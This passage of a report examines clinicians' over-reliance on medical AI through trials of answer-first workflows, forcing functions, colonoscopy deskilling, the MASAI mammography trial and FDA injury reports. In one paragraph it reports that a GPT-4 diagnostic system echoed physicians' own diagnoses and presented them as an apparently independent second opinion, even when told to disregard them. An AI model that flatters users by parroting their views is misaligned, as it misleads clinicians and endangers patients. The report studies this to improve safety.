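Having physicians commit to an answer before seeing the program's output should help most with omission errors, because they will already have looked for what the program might miss. The risk is that they will stick to their own answer even when the program's advice is good.

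In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw its analysis from the start, while others saw it only after writing their own answers using ordinary references. The system also summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

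Physicians who saw the AI output before answering scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, physicians who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Both groups did better than the 75% physicians scored before seeing any AI output.

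The researchers did not plant any errors, and the system scored 87% on its own. Physicians lose points by resisting advice that accurate. The trial therefore gives some idea of the downside of answering first when the AI is mostly right, but hardly any of how well answering first protects physicians when the AI is wrong. There was still some harm among physicians who answered first, whose scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI output and rose in 52.

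Answering before seeing the AI's output took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when physicians saw the output first, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the averages were 723 and 631 seconds, a difference of about a minute and a half that could matter in a busy clinic.

The trial also found a problem specific to chatbots. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them first. Telling the system to disregard the physician's answer did not reliably prevent this. The physician may then mistake the repeated diagnoses for an independent second opinion. A developer can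 avoid the problem by having the system finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

Other studies suggest that people who answer first often reject good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web experiment from 2025, dermatologists kept 487 of 569 correct answers (85.6%) when the AI was wrong. When it was right, they corrected only 139 of 1,384 wrong answers (10%). By the measures described earlier, over-reliance was about 14% and under-reliance about 90%. The researchers think the dermatologists' expertise and the risks of their work made them cautious, so answering first may not be the cause.

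The intensive care physicians in the simulation by Festor and colleagues also chose a dose before they saw the AI's, and then rejected some of its safe recommendations. Eye tracking showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but did not pay more attention to the monitor or the patient's chart afterward. This suggests that disagreeing with the AI did not prompt them to re-examine the patient. Every physician chose a dose first, so the study has no comparison group that saw the AI's dose from the start.

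*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a study from outside medicine, directly compared ways of presenting AI advice. Delaying the advice, or showing it only on request or after a disagreement, did not significantly improve overall performance. When people could ask for advice but did not, they made fewer errors on the pairs the AI got wrong but more on the pairs it got right. When they did ask, they followed the advice more often than people who saw it automatically, whether or not it was correct. They presumably asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to spot a mistake.

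Reading the image before seeing the AI output may protect the radiologist legally. Michael Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that jurors in a later study were more likely to side with the patient when a radiologist who missed a finding had read the image only once, with AI. He acknowledged that reading it twice takes longer, and practices will have to weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

A program can limit the extra time by interrupting only when its result strongly conflicts with the clinician's. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system with a "safety net" that prompts radiologists to reconsider when they have cleared a mammogram that the program rated highly suspicious. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations and 16 seconds for those tagged as normal. Some of the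 difference must come from the images, since suspicious ones take longer to read. The short readings also carry a risk of omission errors.

### Other steps that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer. Examples include answering before seeing the AI's advice, using a checklist, pausing before the diagnosis, and having to name an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues brought the idea into research on AI advice in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarizes their finding that forced reflection reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People tended to find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

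Frustration is a safety problem if it leads people to bypass a step meant to reduce over-reliance. A physician who must type a reason before accepting each recommendation may soon start pasting in the same text every time. A test session of about an hour would probably be too short to show this.

*AI Watchdog* cites a more recent clinical experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. A manufacturer may most want to slow these people down. Forcing someone to pause also doesn't give her the evidence she needs to catch the error, and the risk of violence is hard to judge from a file.

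### Training and practice with errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi's team, general training in the use of language models did not prevent errors. Practicing on wrong output might work better, because clinicians would experience being misled instead of only hearing about it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, a first assessment made without AI, and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. These proposals are sensible, but no clinical trial appears to have compared clinicians who practiced on wrong output with clinicians who did not.

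*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with AI. All the students heard the lecture, so the pilot cannot show whether it made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

Exposure to errors may not be enough to reduce over-reliance. The clinicians in Choudhury's study got feedback after every case and still accepted many wrong recommendations. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 paper on physicians who saw AI classifications alongside treatment outcomes, concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts the AI. The experimenters had not told the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, so the physicians may have assumed that it was reliable and explained its failures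 away.

Practice with wrong output could also make clinicians trust the AI too little. If most of the output in a training session is wrong, clinicians learn that the AI usually fails, and they may carry that belief to a product that is right 95% of the time. A fair trial would give one group practice cases with errors at a realistic rate and another group the same number of cases without errors. Some weeks later, both groups would read new cases with correct and wrong output. If the group that practiced with errors rejected more of the correct output as well as more of the wrong output, it would have learned to distrust the product.

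## Whether test results carry over to clinical practice

Experiments show that clinicians can follow wrong output, but they give only a rough idea of how often this happens at work. Some features of a test exaggerate over-reliance and others hide it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, mammography screening with AI did at least as well as screening without it. Radiologists may still have over-relied on the AI when it missed a cancer, and an overall result can hide such errors. Injury reports to the FDA contain little about over-reliance, and manufacturers publish few results of their own tests.

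### The same mammograms at work and in a test

A few researchers have compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in an experiment. For *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic. They did significantly better in the clinic, and their results there varied less between radiologists. One possible reason is that only a mistake in the clinic could harm a patient.

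Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a closer match between test and clinical readings. They gave ten Australian screening readers 200 examinations each from their own past work. When the readers could see earlier mammograms, agreement between their clinical and test readings was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was only 0.77 when other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, so most of the disagreement was probably ordinary inconsistency.

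Soh's readers tended to find more cancers in the test than at work, although the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference. By design, each reader had missed half of the cancers in their set in the clinic, so their clinical sensitivity on these cases was only about 50%. Some of those misses were presumably due to chance, and a second reading would catch them in either setting. Soh and colleagues point out that in two earlier studies where readers did better in the clinic, they had computer-aided diagnosis or extra images there that the test left out.

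Where radiologists read a test set seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 test-set readings by Australian radiologists, some done at workshops and some at their workplaces, and found no significant difference in performance. However, all of the radiologists knew they were reading a test set, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of having a real patient.

These studies suggest that a test can be a fair guide to how well a group reads mammograms, provided it gives readers the information they would have at work. None of the studies measured reliance on modern AI.

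### Why tests may overstate over-reliance

As the earlier worked example showed, planting many errors makes the AI look more harmful to overall accuracy than it would be in practice. Experimenters may also withhold evidence that would expose an error, such as earlier mammograms. Most studies cited in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found that these reduced false positives without affecting sensitivity. A radiologist who can see that a marked area has looked the same for six years can reasonably dismiss the mark. Without the older images, she may recall the woman because she cannot check whether the area has changed.

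The lack of consequences can also make advice easier to accept. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 physicians working in emergency departments in Türkiye. The physicians looked at 20 chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, then saw the AI's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan. In 339 readings of subtle cases, physicians at first saw no pneumothorax, and in 211 of these (62%) they chose a scan after seeing the AI's alert.

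Ordering a scan in the survey took one click, whereas at work it would expose a patient to radiation and occupy a scanner that someone else might need. The physicians may also have answered hastily or found the questions confusing, since 30% of their paired answers were logically inconsistent. All the AI outputs were correct, so the survey cannot show how many physicians would have accepted bad advice.

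Half of the patients in the survey had a pneumothorax, a far higher proportion than in an ordinary emergency department. Because positive predictive value rises with prevalence, accepting nearly every alert made more sense in the survey than it would in clinical practice.

Clinicians who know that a disease is rare will probably demand stronger evidence before they diagnose it. They should then make fewer commission errors but more omission errors than participants in a test with a high proportion of sick patients. This is a prediction, because no experiments seem to have varied disease prevalence and measured how reliance on clinical AI changes.

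### Why tests may understate it

Participants know that researchers will score their answers, and they often have plenty of time. Soh's readers, for example, had no time limit. By contrast, radiologists in Germany's screening program interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

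Long sessions may change how radiologists read. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analyzed 2.9 million screening readings in Norway. The later a mammogram came in a batch, the less often radiologists called it positive, whether or not the woman had cancer. The study was not about AI, but a similar shift among radiologists who use AI could make them quicker to dismiss false marks and more likely to overlook a cancer the program had not marked. This shift would probably not show up in a test with 20 cases.

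Most experiments also last only an hour or two, which is too short for users to become dependent on a program. Studies of colonoscopy provide some evidence on what happens over months.

### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible polyps on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced such software, looking only at colonoscopies done without AI. According to Sánchez, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the clinics introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterward.

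The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.5 if we treat the patients as independent. The doctors did these colonoscopies without AI output, so they could not have been following wrong output. They may have lost skill, or become less watchful because they were used to the software marking polyps for them.

The main objection is that the study compared two periods without a control group of clinics that did not use AI. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

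A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
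|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp of 5 mm or more after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish decline corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside that interval, but the Polish study counted adenomas, and a polyp of 5 mm or more is not always an adenoma. For the inexperienced group, the adjusted ratio was 1.03, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The whole group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

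Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to what happens when a program that clinicians use every day returns "unable to analyze" for one patient.

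### The MASAI mammography trial

The strongest prospective evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast-screening program. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University says the program also marked suspicious findings on the images.

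*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
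| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the confidence interval was below that limit. However, the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, and the difference was statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial, summarized in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, showed that AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

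These results make it unlikely that over-reliance did serious harm overall. Specificity should have fallen if radiologists had believed many of the program's false marks, and interval cancers should have risen if they had often overlooked cancers because the program gave a low score. The trial also avoids several weaknesses of the experiments, because the patients were real, cancer was as rare as usual, and the radiologists worked with the program for more than a year and a half.

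The totals could still hide omission errors. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The program might have helped radiologists find 30 cancers that would otherwise have become interval cancers and led them to overlook 19 that they would have found alone, which would also leave 11 fewer. It could have helped them find as many as 30, because in a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45% of interval cancers, which the original screening had missed.

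The researchers could look for hidden omission errors by also running the program on the control group's mammograms and comparing how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that the program scored low. This comparison would not isolate over-reliance, because low-scoring mammograms had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group. A lower detection rate in the AI group could come from losing the second reader.

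The workflow may have limited the harm, because a second radiologist read every examination with the highest score, where a false mark was most likely to look convincing. Examinations with low scores had less protection because only one radiologist read them. A hospital that buys the same program but uses it differently cannot assume the same results.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the program's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. Radiologists could therefore over-rely on the AI only at the conference.

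### Injury reports to FDA

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Researchers searched it for machine-learning devices and found 266 events from January 2015 to October 2021. They classified 248 (93%) as problems with the device and 18 (7%) as problems with how people used it.

| Main cause | Events | Events in which a patient came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 (13%) |
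| Use | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were about four times as likely as other problems to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events, mostly because of mechanical faults such as unexpected movement. Without that machine, use problems would make up about a fifth of the remaining events.

More than half of the 43 harmful events involved extra X-ray exposure, usually because staff had to repeat a failed scan. Some harm came from use problems, such as radiation treatment delivered to the wrong place after users accidentally moved the target. In another case, the software recommended insulin and carbohydrate together, but the user gave the patient only the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

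The events closest to over-reliance involved a consumer ECG device. Five people received a "normal sinus rhythm" result while having a heart attack, which the device could not detect. One, who had a completely blocked artery, delayed going to the hospital because of the result. The manufacturer attributed all five events to use error because the labeling said the device did not detect heart attacks. That may be correct under the regulations, but the labeling did little to help these five people.

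Only one of the 266 events involved computer-assisted detection software, so MAUDE provides almost no evidence about radiologists who believe a false mark or overlook an unmarked cancer. Such errors are hard to report because a missed cancer can go unnoticed for years, and even then people may not connect it with the software. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, and only 14 were voluntary.

Under-reporting probably makes the 7% figure for problems that come from use too low, and it could also make use problems look more dangerous than they are. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury even if nobody is hurt, but a user who almost acts on a wrong result has little reason to tell FDA. If people reported only one in ten harmless use problems, there would have been 80 of them, not 8. Harm would then have occurred in 10 of 90 use problems (11%), slightly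 less than the figure for device problems. If people also failed to report many harmful cases, the share of use problems that caused harm would be higher.

MAUDE also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can turn these counts into error rates. A lack of reports is not evidence of safety either. FDA once warned health care providers that some of them might not understand the intended use of software for detecting blocked brain arteries, yet the researchers' search covered such software and found no reports about it.

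### What manufacturers publish

Public summaries of FDA's decisions provide little of this missing evidence. FDA had cleared 691 AI devices by July 2023, but the summaries for only 30 (4.3%) listed user errors as a risk. Six summaries overall cited a randomized trial, and three gave results for patients, such as survival. These figures don't include a separate count of human factors results. Such results seem to be rare, since only one of the four files on the consumer products described earlier gave any figures on over-reliance.

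Triage software made up 59% of the 104 AI products for reading medical images that FDA cleared from January 2016 to October 2023. FDA's main test for this type of product measures how accurate the software is on its own, without users, so it cannot show whether a radiologist takes an unflagged scan less seriously.

FDA may have seen more than it publishes, because a summary is much shorter than the manufacturer's submission. But a hospital choosing between two products usually has only the public version, and it can't compare them if each summary says only that the product is safe for its intended users. Manufacturers could help by publishing the number of participants, the test scenarios in which the AI's result was wrong or missing, and the number of people who made each critical error.

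### What to monitor after release

Hospitals and manufacturers could measure reliance directly once a product is in use. Published examples of such monitoring are hard to find, but most of the data needed already passes through hospital computer systems.

| Measure | What to record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often clinicians reject the program's findings | It does not show whether they were right |
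| Agreement on known errors | What clinicians decided when the output later proved wrong | Nobody discovers some of the errors |
| Action after a failed analysis | Whether the patient had a repeat test, a referral or neither | Patients may get care elsewhere |

The override rate is the easiest measure to calculate, but like the agreement rate in experiments, it doesn't show whether clinicians were right to accept or reject the program's output. In the earlier screening example, radiologists at two hospitals could each reject 90% of the program's 1,048 flags, yet one hospital could recall 51 of the 54 flagged women with cancer and the other only 11.

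Changes in the rejection rate are more useful. If radiologists reject 90% of flags in January and 70% in December, they may have begun to check less carefully, but the program may also have improved after an update, or the hospital may be seeing sicker patients. Someone would have to review a sample of the accepted flags to find out.

How often radiologists agree with the program when it is known to be wrong is closer to the measures used in experiments. A hospital would collect cases in which a biopsy, a later scan or an interval cancer proved the program wrong, then check what the radiologist had decided at the time. It would also need to know how radiologists do on similar cases without the program, which it could learn by having them record their own reading before they see the program's output for a small random sample of patients.

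A good program makes few errors of any one kind, so they are hard to collect. The program in the screening example misses six cancers for every 10,000 women, so a hospital would need to screen about 167,000 women to collect 100 missed cancers. Few hospitals could do this alone, but a national screening program or a manufacturer with many customers could. They would also have to wait for interval cancers to appear, as the MASAI researchers did.

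Failed analyses are more common and easier to follow up. A clinic could record how many patients with an ungradable eye photograph had another photograph or saw a specialist within, say, 60 days. If 30 of 100 had neither, the clinic would need to find out whether staff misread the message as an all-clear or patients could not make the journey. Clearer wording might help if staff misread the message, but patients who could not travel would need an appointment closer to home.
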